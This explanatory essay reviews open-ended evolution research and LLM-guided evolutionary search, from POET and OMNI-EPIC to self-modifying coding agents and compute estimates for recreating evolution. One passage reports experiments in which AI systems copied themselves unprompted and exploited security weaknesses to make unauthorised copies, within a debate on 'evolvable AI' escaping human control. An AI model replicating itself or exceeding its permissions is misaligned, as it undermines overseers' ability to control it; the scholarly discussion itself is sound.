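That judgement about jittery gaits is easy to make by eye but hard to turn into a measurement. In 1992 Mark Bedau proposed measures called activity statistics, based on the idea that useful innovations tend to spread and last. *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* describes a version in which a species' activity is its population size, minus the part that chance could explain, added up over the species' lifetime. For example, a species with 100 members for 50 time steps has a total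 of 5,000. If a species with no advantage would typically total 1,000, the other 4,000 counts as a sign of adaptation.

Bedau averaged this figure over all species, measured the activity of new species separately, and used the results to sort systems into four classes. The fossil record since the Cambrian period falls into class 4, the most open-ended, but Tierra does not.

An artificial world called Geb passed the most demanding version of the test. Stanley and colleagues were still dissatisfied, because observers saw creatures learning to chase each other or become faster, but little else of interest. A test based only on numbers and persistence cannot distinguish a slightly faster creature from a new kind of animal.

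*Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (2016) gives a more formal definition. If C(t) is the complexity of a system at time t, the system is open-ended when:

∀t ∃t′: C(t′) > C(t)

A system is open-ended if it eventually exceeds any level of complexity it reaches. Whether a system meets this definition depends on how one measures complexity. For example, if complexity means the number of digits, a program that counts 1, 2, 3 and so on is open-ended.

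Minimal criterion coevolution is a less trivial example. In this algorithm, a maze may reproduce if at least one robot can solve it, and a robot may reproduce if it can solve at least one maze, so the mazes get more complex as the robots improve. Stanley and colleagues imagined running it for a billion years and finding mazes the size of the solar system, with robots able to solve them. They were unsure whether this would achieve what researchers in the field really hope for.

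Researchers still do not fully agree on how to define open-ended evolution, according to *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025). *Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System* (2024) examines how novelty, complexity and adaptation relate to each other. Separating them is useful because a system can have one without the others. For instance, novelty search generates novelty without any evident pressure to adapt, according to *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019). The overview also concluded that artificial life had not matched the open-endedness of biological evolution, and that researchers did not understand the mechanisms well enough to engineer it.

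### POET

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, tested POET, the obstacle-course generator that Clune helped to build, with a simulated two-legged walker. The walker earns points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. It solves a course by reaching the end with at least 230 points. POET starts with one flat course and an untrained neural network that controls the walker, and then repeats four steps:

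1. **Mutate a course.** Once a walker scores at least 200 on its course, POET can copy the course and change the numbers that describe it, such as the height of the stumps, the width of the gaps and the roughness of the ground.
2. **Check the difficulty.** POET tries a copy of the parent course's walker on the new course. A score below 50 means the course is too hard, and one above 300 means it is too easy. POET gives priority to the most novel of the courses that pass, and retires the oldest courses when it has too many.
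3. **Train the walkers.** Each walker practises on its own course. At each training step, the program tests 512 slightly altered versions of the walker's network and moves the network towards the ones that did well.
4. **Transfer walkers.** From time to time, POET tries each walker on the other courses, both as it is and after one step of training. If a visitor does better than the resident walker, a copy of the visitor takes over.

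Training in the third step works much like gradient descent. The evolutionary part of POET consists mainly of mutating and selecting courses and moving walkers between them.

Transfer can get a walker out of a local optimum. In one run, the walker on flat ground learned to shuffle in a crouch. At iteration 400, POET created a course with small stumps and gave it a copy of this walker, which often stumbled until it learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, the upright walker moved back to the flat course and replaced the crouching one. Given 3,000 iterations, the upright gait reached a score of 349. When Wang and colleagues turned transfer off and kept training the crouching walker for as long, it reached only 309.

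The POET paper also describes an attempt to solve five of POET's difficult courses without POET, by training new walkers on each from scratch with the same training method. The best scores ranged from 13.6 to 39.6, far below the 230 needed. The walkers learned to go forward and then freeze in front of an obstacle, because standing still avoided the penalty for falling.

Next, they built a curriculum by hand that began with flat ground and gradually enlarged the obstacles until they matched a course that POET had solved. They graded the target courses by how many of three thresholds they passed, for stump height, gap width and roughness, all set above the values in a standard "hardcore" version of the task. The curriculum often worked for courses that passed one threshold, but it failed on those that passed two or three. POET solved courses of every grade in each of three runs. In three more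 runs without transfer, it solved none that passed all three thresholds.

The comparison with the curriculum somewhat favors POET. All the targets were courses that POET had already solved, and nobody can choose a course in advance and direct POET to solve it. The curriculum also received only as much training as POET had used on the target's direct line of ancestors, which leaves out POET's training on other courses at the same time. The runs without transfer are better evidence because they changed only one part of the same system.

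### Enhanced POET

The original courses had a few kinds of obstacle with fixed maximum sizes, so POET was bound to run out of new courses. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) used an evolving neural network to generate the ground instead. The network takes a horizontal position and outputs the height of the ground there. It starts simple and gains neurons and connections by mutation, so in theory it can produce any landscape.

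They then needed a way to recognise a new kind of landscape without choosing features in advance, so they compared how walkers rank on different courses. A walker that holds one leg up wastes energy and may come last on flat ground but first among tall stumps. With five walkers, the program converts their ranks into evenly spaced numbers from −0.5 to 0.5. The distance between two courses is then 0 if the walkers finish in the same order on both, and about 1.58 if the order is reversed.

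This partly solves the problem of deciding which differences matter, a problem that limits novelty search and MAP-Elites. On the original courses, it needed about 82% more computation than a hand-designed measure to produce equally varied and difficult results. It still depends on a score that people chose, since the program cannot rank walkers without one.

A stricter transfer rule cut the chance from about 50% to 22% that a visiting walker would replace the resident. POET then produced the same variety and difficulty with about 20% less computation, so probably many of the original transfers were lucky results that did not help.

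To measure progress, Wang and colleagues counted the "accumulated number of novel environments created and solved", or ANNECS. A course counts if it is neither too easy nor too hard when judged against every walker the run has produced so far, and if the system later solves it. A full run of 60,000 iterations took about 12 days on 750 processor cores. The original POET's count levelled off after around 20,000 iterations. Enhanced POET's count rose almost in a straight line to the end, slowing slightly after 30,000.

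This is good evidence that a better design can postpone stagnation. The courses also got harder, which the count alone can't show because a long series of slightly different hills could produce the same number. Wang and colleagues took 15 courses from early, middle and late in the runs and tried to solve them with two standard training methods, both directly and with a simple curriculum. These methods could solve early courses but did far worse than POET on the middle and late ones.

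### Why innovation slows down

Wang and colleagues say the original POET levelled off because it had exhausted its environment. This is plausible, but Enhanced POET changed both the algorithm and the way it describes courses, so comparing the two versions does not show how much each change contributed.

Enhanced POET's developers attribute its slight slowdown to harder courses taking longer to solve, which means the program creates new ones less often. In the 2019 experiments, courses that passed one difficulty threshold took an average of 638 iterations to solve, those that passed two took 1,180, and those that passed all three took 2,178. The time nearly doubled with each additional threshold. If that pattern continued over many more thresholds, a search could keep innovating in principle but become too slow to be useful.

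Enhanced POET would probably level off eventually. The physics of its world and the walker's body never change, so at some point there will be no new ground that the walker can physically cross. Wang and colleagues expect this and attribute it to the obstacle-course world rather than the algorithm. The walker's neural network also has a fixed size of about 2,800 adjustable numbers, which limits how much it can learn however varied its courses are.

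Another possible cause is that the walkers never meet, so they cannot create opportunities for one another as gazelles did for cheetahs. Stanley and colleagues think that full open-endedness probably requires individuals to evolve in response to each other. In 2014 Lisa Soros and Stanley proposed three conditions for open-ended evolution: new individuals must create new ways for others to qualify to reproduce, individuals must decide for themselves how to interact with the world, and their size and complexity must have no fixed limit. POET partly meets the first condition, because new courses can descend from a course once a walker masters it, but it does not meet the other two. These conditions are hypotheses, and Stanley has since relaxed the second.

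Organisms may also invent things, such as language, that make later evolution more open-ended. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* attributes this idea to Pattee and Sayama. If they are right, a run lasting a few days could end long before its most inventive period. But the idea could also be used to excuse any disappointing system, and only much longer runs could test it.

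### Letting a language model choose the problems

Removing the limits on what a system can create brings back the problem of endless trivial novelty. A program can look for tasks on which its agent is making progress, but the agent could make progress forever by learning to kick a ball into slightly different parts of a goal. Researchers have also tried to write formulas for what makes a task interesting, but programs that optimised those formulas behaved pathologically.

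*OMNI* (Zhang et al., 2023) left that judgement to a language model instead. The system chose tasks that were interesting and at the right level for the agent. This worked better than choosing tasks at random or by learning progress alone, but the system could choose only from a narrow range of tasks that people had defined.

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) removed that restriction by having a language model write new tasks in code. The system keeps an archive of tasks that its robots have learned or failed to learn. It picks a task from the archive at random, finds the most similar ones, and asks a language model to suggest a new task that the robots could learn next. A language model then writes Python code for the simulated world, the reward and the conditions that end an attempt. If the code does not compile, the model can try to fix it up to five times.

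Before training begins, a language model compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive and discards it if it is not interesting enough. If the task passes, a robot trains on it, starting from what an earlier robot learned. Another component decides whether the robot succeeded. The system adds successes to the archive. It revises failed tasks a limited number of times and records them as failures if no robot can learn them. The recorded failures help the language model choose what to suggest next.

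Faldor and colleagues tested this with a simulated R2-D2 robot that could do nothing, move forwards or backwards, turn either way, or jump. They report that the system kept suggesting new challenges and adapted their difficulty to what the robots had learned. This result supports the idea that a language model can provide a varied curriculum, but it is weaker evidence that the variety would last, since POET's early progress also looked promising before it levelled off.

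Because the tasks are computer code, OMNI-EPIC could in principle create anything a computer can simulate, including new laws of physics. In these tests it wrote code for only one existing physics simulator, so its tasks were still limited by that simulator's physics. The language model may also limit the system because it both generates the tasks and filters them for interest. Both steps could miss the same kind of stepping stone, especially one that would look dull to people.

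Some later projects relax other limits. The programs in DEI, described earlier, fight each other, which provides the interaction that POET lacks. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) describes a search over artificial universes, so the rules of the world can vary too. The search uses measures of complexity and evolutionary activity to look for universes with complex patterns and long-lasting evolution. It may find more promising worlds than a person would design, but those measures are disputed, and a universe could score well on them and still be as limited as Geb.

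### Breeders and ecosystems

In Avida, POET and OMNI-EPIC, people decide what to reward or choose a language model to help decide. In Tierra, nobody chose what to reward, and programs became common simply because they were good at getting copied. Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry drew a similar distinction in an April 2026 *PNAS* article on "evolvable AI", meaning AI systems that can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. Their abstract, which The Living Library reposted as *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, contrasts "breeder" scenarios, where people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, with "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises from an open environment.

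Researchers who choose what an evolutionary search rewards can select for the abilities that general AI needs, but they may run out of useful things to reward. A simulated ecosystem can keep producing new problems, because each successful organism changes the conditions for the others. However, it favours whatever spreads, which need not include intelligence. In Tierra, a simulation of self-copying programs, the organisms that spread included parasites.

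Some systems have features of both. In minimal criterion coevolution, a person writes the rule that a maze must be solvable, but whether a particular maze passes depends on which robots have evolved.

Müller and his colleagues are mainly worried about AI that evolves outside human control. The philosopher Maarten Boudry agreed that this would be a serious threat but thought they had exaggerated how close it was. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) pointed to experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which they exploited security weaknesses to make unauthorised copies. They accepted that this was "not yet a consequence of evolution". The copies would evolve only if they also had inherited differences that affected how well they spread. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) found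 the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but wanted measurable thresholds for when a system is evolvable enough to need controls.

### More tasks, but not more general agents

None of these systems has shown sustained growth towards general ability. Enhanced POET comes closest to sustained innovation, but its walkers often specialise in particular kinds of ground, as Wang and colleagues found when they tested walkers from the first 80 solved courses on one another's courses. OMNI-EPIC also trains a separate specialist for each task, although each may start from an earlier one. A growing collection of specialists can become more varied without containing any agent that is good at many things.

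POET's designers suggested ways to encourage more general agents, such as scoring each walker on several courses at once, or using POET's courses to train a system that gets better at learning new tasks. The second idea resembles Clune's plan for AI-generating algorithms. To check whether such a system was becoming more general, researchers could periodically test its agents on tasks unlike any in their training and see whether later agents learned them faster than earlier ones had. ANNECS doesn't measure this, because the number of new courses could keep rising even if every walker remained a specialist.

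## Whether language-model-guided search also stalls

A language model can change several parts of a program in one edit, so a search that uses one can cross fitness valleys that stop random mutation. Such searches still tend to improve quickly and then level off, often well short of the best known solutions. They get stuck in a different kind of local optimum, where they keep producing new programs that use the same approach when a better score would require a different one.

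### Agents that rewrite their own code

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Nobody can prove this for most changes to real AI systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaces proof with testing. Its system evolves coding agents, each made up of a fixed language model and code that gives the model tools and instructions. The agent can edit that code.

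A run starts with one simple agent that can only run commands and edit files. The system then repeats these steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results and proposes one new feature for itself.
3. The parent writes the feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on 10 coding tasks, and on more if it does well.
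5. The new agent joins the archive if it still runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

Changing an agent's code is itself a coding task, so an agent that gets better at coding should also get better at improving itself.

Zhang and colleagues kept the weaker agents because a system that relies on test results can get stuck in a local optimum. In one run, the best agent had two ancestors, from iterations 4 and 56, that scored lower than their parents. A search that accepted only improvements would have discarded them. Some of these lower scores may have been due to chance, since an agent that solves 40% of tasks on average will often score about six percentage points higher or lower on a 60-task test.

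Over 80 iterations, the share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of problems from real Python projects. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and learned to try a task several times and pick the best answer. These changes also helped when the agents ran on other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%.

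Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with parts removed. When the original agent made all the changes, scores rose at first but soon levelled off. When the system kept only its latest working agent, one bad change made later progress harder. The full system beat both versions on both benchmarks. But a single SWE-bench run took about two weeks, and its best agent scored below the best commercial systems of the time. It is unclear whether a longer run would have kept improving. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides the search by scoring each agent's clade, meaning the agent and its descendants.

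### Rewriting the way agents improve

Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine cannot change the procedure that turns test results into an instruction about what to improve. People wrote this procedure, and it works only for coding. In other fields, being good at the task may not make an agent good at rewriting itself. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines the part that does the task and the part that modifies agents into one program, which can rewrite both.

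On Polyglot, hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the earlier system's. Zhang and colleagues also tested them on two tasks outside ordinary coding. One was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The other was to write reward functions, the scoring rules used to train a simulated four-legged robot. These are the median test scores from five runs, with 95% confidence intervals:

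| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Improvement procedure never changes | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| No archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine adapted by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |

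The starting agent's score of zero on paper review exaggerates the gain. Its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the improvement was learning the correct one. Hyperagents saved people the work of adapting the system by hand, but they did not outperform the hand-adapted version by a statistically significant margin.

In the robot task, the agents practised by writing rewards that taught the robot to walk, and then had to write one that made it raise its body as high as possible. Standing tall is a local optimum that scores well, but jumping scores higher. The version adapted by hand often produced rewards for standing, while hyperagents nearly always produced rewards that led to jumping.

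Some of what the hyperagents learned also carried over to a new field. After evolving on paper review and robot reward design, they were much better than the starting agent at producing agents to grade olympiad mathematics. Zhang and colleagues note that the language model, the tests and the main method of choosing parents stayed fixed, and that they have not shown unlimited or self-accelerating improvement. Their main runs lasted at most 100 iterations, which is short for judging whether a search eventually stalls.

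### New candidates, old ideas

A search can seem to be working because its candidates keep changing, even when the ideas behind them do not. Ran, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *An Important Bottleneck in LLM Optimizers*, call a design idea shared by many candidates a "principle". They model the search as choosing a principle with some probability, then choosing a candidate that uses it. They use "principle-level collapse" to describe a search in which the probabilities concentrate on a few principles and stop changing, while the candidates still vary.

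To measure this, they take the best candidates found so far and calculate the share π(p) that use each principle p. The effective number of principles is:

N = exp(−Σ π(p) ln π(p))

N is 2 if 50 molecules are split evenly between two chemical scaffolds, and about 1.1 if 49 of them share one scaffold. Ran and colleagues count a run as strong evidence of collapse if N is low, progress has stopped with at least 30% of the budget left, and a much better solution is known to exist. They need the last condition to distinguish a stuck search from a finished one. A search for general AI has no known solution to compare with, so this kind of stall would be much harder to recognise.

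They tested several search methods on three kinds of problem: designing molecules, writing fast programs for graphics processors, and choosing a few members of a network whose average state tracks that of the whole network. The main language models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Of the 161 runs they could assess, 78.3% showed at least limited evidence of collapse and 55.3% showed strong evidence.

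In the 20 main molecule runs, progress stopped after an average of 23% to 62% of the budget, depending on the model. The effective number of scaffolds fell from around 40 to between 1.2 and 2.6. No run scored above 4.3, while the best known molecule scores 4.699. That molecule was the best from 100 earlier runs with one of the same search methods, so the method can sometimes find much better molecules, though a typical run would be expected to do worse.

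On the graphics programs, 64 of 80 runs ended with at most two effective approaches and a program that took at least twice as long as an expert's. The code still varied a lot. For three of the four models, the final programs differed by 0.55 to 0.72 on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means nothing in common. A monitor that checked only for differences between programs would have missed the stall.

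The likely cause, as in fitness valleys, is that a new approach usually starts as a rough version and has to compete with a polished version of the old one. The search typically wrote dozens more programs using a new approach if its first version was faster, but only a handful if it was slower. The expert's approach almost always started out slower, and it reached expert speed only in runs where the search kept developing it. This is a correlation, but it held even for approaches that appeared early enough to leave plenty of time to develop them.

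The search does not always collapse, and narrowing it is not always harmful. On a 62-member network, where Ran and colleagues could check every possible choice, none of the 25 runs collapsed, and one method came within 4.4% of the best answer every time. On one easier graphics operation, all 25 runs beat the expert program by a wide margin, even though 24 of them had settled on at most two approaches.

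### Strong optimisers make small improvements

An earlier study, *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, found that narrowing often accompanies success, although Ran and colleagues treat it as a warning sign. The earlier study compared 15 language models on eight tasks, including planning routes, packing bins and finding equations. Every model used the same search method, starting candidates and budget.

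Models that solved the tasks better without any search tended to finish with better results. But models with nearly the same initial ability often finished with very different results. DeepSeek-V3 did best in the first generation but did not make the largest gains afterwards. On a 60-city route problem, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral 7B performed similarly without search. During the search, Gemini gradually concentrated on similar, better routes, while Mistral kept moving between unrelated ones and improved little.

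How often a language model produced a new best result explained about twice as much of the variation in final performance as its initial ability did. The study also measured the local refinement rate, which is how often a new candidate beat its parents. Adding this rate to a statistical model that already included initial ability and the size of each change raised the share of variation explained from 20% to 37%. Initial ability was then no longer a significant predictor.

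In another test, the researchers paired models that had similar initial ability but differed in how reliably they improved on parents. As the less reliable model in each pair wrote a larger share of the candidates, results got steadily worse on route planning and bin packing, and less consistently worse on improving a written prompt. Swapping models changes more than the refinement rate, so this supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. A cheaper model that makes reliable small improvements may therefore be a better variation operator than a stronger general model.

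The two studies conflict less than they first appear to, because each run in the comparison of models produced only 300 candidates, whereas the molecule searches produced 5,000. Steady refinement may work best in a short search but still leave a long one stuck in a local optimum. The comparison also kept only the highest-scoring candidates and bred from the top fifth. Unusual but weaker candidates had little chance to survive, so the study could not show whether novelty would help in a long search with an archive. Most of the models it compared were also from 2024 or earlier.

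### Changing the search when progress slows

*AdaEvolve* (2026) describes a system that responds to stalls as they happen. It divides programs into separate populations, called islands, and tracks how quickly each is improving. Let δ be the latest proportional gain in an island's best score, or zero if there was none. The system updates a running average, G, and uses it to set the probability of exploring, I:

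G = ρG + (1 − ρ)δ²

I = 0.1 + 0.6 / (1 + √G)

Here ρ controls how slowly past gains lose influence, and the second formula leaves out a tiny constant. When the system explores, it picks a parent at random and prompts the language model for something different. Otherwise it favours high-scoring parents and prompts for refinements. It also gives more turns to islands that are making progress, and starts a new island if all of them stall.

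If these measures do not help, a language model reviews the failed attempts and suggests a new approach to the model that writes the programs. In one run on fitting 26 circles into a square, the score stalled at 2.541 after seven iterations. At iteration 15, the reviewing model suggested using a standard numerical optimiser to adjust the circles' positions, and the next program scored 2.610. The run eventually reached 2.636, just above AlphaEvolve's 2.635, and then stopped improving.

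Suggesting new approaches mattered most on this problem. Over three runs, the full system scored 2.629 on average, compared with 2.521 without the suggestions. With a fixed 30% chance of exploring, the average was 2.591. The adaptive version may have done better than this mainly because it explored more, rather than because it adapted. By its formula, an island that has stopped improving explores 70% of the time, and one that gains 10% at every step still explores about 65% of the time.

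*AdaEvolve* also reports results on Frontier-CS, a set of 172 open-ended computer science problems scored from 0 to 100. Each search method made 50 calls to GPT-5 per problem:

| Method | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve | 61.33 | 75.15 |
| OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve | 50.75 | 56.37 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 47.79 | 46.22 |
| GEPA | 43.04 | 33.68 |
| One GPT-5 call, no search | 20.64 | 0 |

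ShinkaEvolve tries to avoid wasted tests by rejecting proposed programs that are too similar to earlier ones. It also learns which of several language models to use. On circle packing, its average score was lower than OpenEvolve's with GPT-5 (2.464 versus 2.531) but higher with Gemini 3 Pro (2.622 versus 2.541). These comparisons test the whole system, so they don't isolate the effect of rejecting similar programs.

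In *EvoX*, Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) let a language model rewrite the search strategy itself. The strategy determines which programs to copy, which others to show the model as examples, and whether to ask for a small refinement or a new design. If the best score improves too little within a tenth of the budget, the model writes a new strategy, using a record of how earlier ones performed. The search keeps all its programs when the strategy changes.

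One task was to write a program that removes noise from a changing signal. EvoX began by choosing parents at random, then switched to refining the best program, which did not help. From iteration 40 it combined programs with different strengths, such as a smooth result and a fast response, and this produced the largest gain. Its final score was 34.1% higher than a search that used the random strategy throughout. On Frontier-CS, EvoX had a mean of 62.6 and a median of 75.5, almost the same as AdaEvolve's.

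EvoX can still get stuck. In the Heilbronn triangle problem, the goal is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. With GPT-5, EvoX averaged 0.0316, slightly below ShinkaEvolve's 0.0319. Liu and colleagues say that some of their runs converged early to strong local optima and could not improve much within 100 iterations.

Another remedy is to keep different approaches apart from the start. Li and Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Adaptive Graph-of-Islands Evolution for Automatic Feature Engineering with LLMs*, evolve programs that calculate useful new columns for a table of data. They argue that once one type of calculation does well, its programs fill the examples shown to the language model, which then proposes more of the same. Their system gives each of five types its own population. When one population stops improving, the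 language model combines its programs with those from another. The system beat most rival methods on 29 datasets, but people had to name the five types in advance, just as they have to choose the features for MAP-Elites.

These results are good evidence that a search does worse with a fixed strategy, but weaker evidence of how much worse, because AdaEvolve and EvoX share a code repository and their developers ran the competing systems themselves.

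### Comparisons with simple sampling

A complicated search is worth using only if it beats simpler methods that cost the same. The simplest is to ask the language model for many independent answers and keep the best. The Frontier-CS table compares searches that had 50 calls per problem with a model that had one call and no search, so it does not show whether search beats repeated sampling. A model that solves a problem in 5% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 50 independent attempts, so repeated sampling alone could close much of the gap.

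In a fairer comparison, AlphaEvolve outperformed the same language model working without evolution. But the comparison covered only two problems, too few to show how often building on earlier candidates helps.

Liu and colleagues compared several fixed strategies on the Heilbronn triangle problem. Two simple strategies that mostly refined the best candidates had the strongest starts, while MAP-Elites lagged behind. All the fixed strategies levelled off early, and EvoX improved on each of them when it started from the same strategy. On a different task, reducing the cost of sending data between cloud regions, Gemini 3 Pro made substantial progress even when the search chose parents at random. This suggests that the search method sometimes matters little when the language model is strong enough.

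Searches that run for the same number of iterations can also differ greatly in cost. With GPT-5, EvoX and GEPA each spent less than $1 on language-model use to score above 0.031 on the Heilbronn triangle problem, while ShinkaEvolve spent $7.60 and OpenEvolve $15.40. GEPA then stopped at 0.0323 while EvoX reached 0.0339, so a low initial cost is a poor predictor of a search's final score.

Restarting from scratch is another simple option, and the molecule results suggest it deserves a proper test. If one run in 100 finds an excellent molecule, many short runs might do better than one long run that spends half its budget stuck.

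### Poor control or missing knowledge

The success of AdaEvolve and EvoX suggests that stalls are an engineering problem, in which the language model can already produce better ideas but the search stops prompting for them or discards them too soon. A less optimistic view is that a search can only rearrange what the model learned in training, so better control helps only until those ideas run out. Ran and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Redko and colleagues, which found that language models improving code relied more on prior knowledge than on feedback from tests.

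The case studies fit both views. The numerical optimiser that ended the stall in AdaEvolve's circle-packing search was a standard technique, so it was already in the model's training data, and better control of the search led the model to use it. The resulting packing slightly beat the best human result, which shows that known methods can lead to new results, but not that the search can invent a method absent from the training data.

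Ran and colleagues tried to increase variety on the molecule problem, but their changes helped only a little. The average best score was 4.03 for the ordinary search, 4.11 with web search and 4.17 with two language models working together. The highest average, 4.29, came from a system that also trained one of its models during the search. Across 65 runs with methods of this kind, 73.8% still showed evidence of collapse, and only four scored above 4.6.

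Giving the search a better idea produced larger but less consistent gains. When Ran and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4 Flash a hint stating the principle behind the best molecules, without showing it the molecules, its average rose from 4.00 to 4.70, matching the best known result. DeepSeek could evidently use the principle but had not settled on it by itself. Claude Sonnet 5 also improved greatly. GPT-5.4 remained far below the best result even with the hint from the start, and Qwen did slightly worse with the hint.

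The results for the graphics programs point more towards poor control. In some runs the model came up with the expert's approach, but the search failed to develop it. A general warning at the start against settling too early made the final programs about 17% faster on average, although it contained no technical information. Naming the expert's approach at the start made them about 17% slower. The model often adopted the approach but could not write a fast version of it.

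A simple experiment could distinguish the two explanations for a particular problem. Researchers would collect thousands of independent proposals from the language model, without any search, and check whether the winning principle ever appears. If it appears but the search repeatedly discards it, better control of the search should help. If it never appears, the model may lack the idea, although a rare idea could also be missing by chance.

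A stronger test would be to train two small language models on the same text, but with every mention of a particular technique removed for the second model. Both models would work on problems that need that technique, using a fixed search, an adaptive search and repeated sampling, each with the same amount of compute. If the second model reinvented the technique under adaptive search, that would be strong evidence that good control can take a search beyond what its model was taught. If only the first model succeeded, whichever method was used, missing knowledge would explain the second model's failure better than poor search control. Adding random mutations to the second model's search would show whether blind variation can supply what the model lacks, and how many more tests that takes.

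## How much computation evolving general AI would take

Random mutation needs more tests than informed changes do, and every test uses computation. Natural evolution gives a rough idea of how much computation is needed, because it produced general intelligence without informed changes. Computer scientists count computation in FLOP (single arithmetic operations) and measure a computer's speed in FLOPS (FLOP per second).

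### Counting neurons

Scoring the candidates usually takes more computation than any other part of an evolutionary search. To score a candidate for intelligence, a computer probably has to simulate the candidate's brain developing, learning and thinking. Shulman and Bostrom therefore estimated the computation needed to repeat evolution by counting neurons instead of organisms.

The world has about 10¹⁹ insects. One estimate assumes that each has 100,000 neurons, as many as a fruit fly, which is generous because most small insects may have only a few thousand. That makes 10²⁴ neurons, and multiplying by ten to cover all other animals brings the total to 10²⁵. Humans hardly affect this total, since all the human brains alive at any time before farming held fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons.

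The computation needed to simulate a neuron depends on the level of detail. A very simple model needs about 1,000 FLOPS, and a realistic model of the neuron's electrical activity needs 1.2 million. Modelling the neuron's separate parts multiplies the latter figure by 1,000 to 10,000, while treating groups of neurons as single units can reduce the simple model's figure by a factor of 100 to 1,000. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the simulation must also run a billion times faster than real time. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that this would take 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOPS.

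The lower figure appears to be a slip. The least demanding models need about 1 FLOPS per neuron, so running 10²⁵ neurons a billion times faster than real time would take 10³⁴ FLOPS, a thousand times the printed figure. The upper figure does follow from the paper's inputs.

A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so the printed range comes to 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP in total. The correction raises the lower end to 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP. As of September 2025, the largest published estimate of the computation used to train an AI model was about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Repeating evolution would therefore take 15 to 25 orders of magnitude more computation using the corrected range, or 12 to 25 using the printed one.

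In 2012 the fastest supercomputer ran at 10¹⁶ FLOPS, and ordinary computers were getting ten times faster every 6.7 years. At that rate, reaching the printed lower figure would have taken about a century. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown much faster, roughly fivefold a year, partly because companies have bought far more chips. If that growth could continue, it would close the corrected gap in 21 to 35 years.

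A later estimate of the human brain's computing power suggests a narrower range. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, estimated 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOPS, based on what the brain's mechanisms might require. Dividing that by roughly 10¹¹ neurons gives 100 to a million FLOPS per neuron, which would put evolution's total at 3 × 10⁴³ to 3 × 10⁴⁷ FLOP. Insect neurons may take less computation to simulate, because human neurons have many connections.

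### The evolution anchor

In 2020 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra made a similar estimate, called the evolution anchor, in a report on when AI might transform the world. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes her reasoning. She assumed that the average ancestor had a brain like that of a nematode, a tiny worm, which performs about 10,000 FLOPS. About 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time, over 10¹⁶ seconds:

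10¹⁶ × 10²¹ × 10⁴ = 10⁴¹ FLOP

This is close to the corrected lower figure from Shulman and Bostrom, because both calculations put the total computation of the world's animal brains at 10²⁵ FLOPS, one by counting insects and the other by counting worms. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since Shulman and Bostrom's figures for the computation needed to simulate a neuron span ten orders of magnitude.

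Cotra gave the evolution anchor only 10% of the weight in her forecast. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, describe it as a soft upper bound, reasoning that human methods should be at least as efficient as natural selection. Several critics thought the computation needed could exceed the anchor's estimate.

Sempere objected that the estimate covers only animals' brains and leaves out the world they need to live in. He was unsure how detailed that world would have to be, and suggested anything from the video game Minecraft, which needs about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOPS, to a whole planet with a realistic atmosphere. Ahuja and Schmidt calculated that running Minecraft's hardware for a billion years would add about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a negligible amount. But that is for one computer shared by every animal on Earth. If each of the 10²¹ worms needed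 its own, the total would rise to about 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP.

A shared world is a more reasonable assumption. Using as much computation for the world as for the brains would only double the total and give every ten-metre square of the Earth's surface about four times the computing power that Minecraft needs. Sempere's objection is therefore serious only if intelligence requires a much more detailed world than that.

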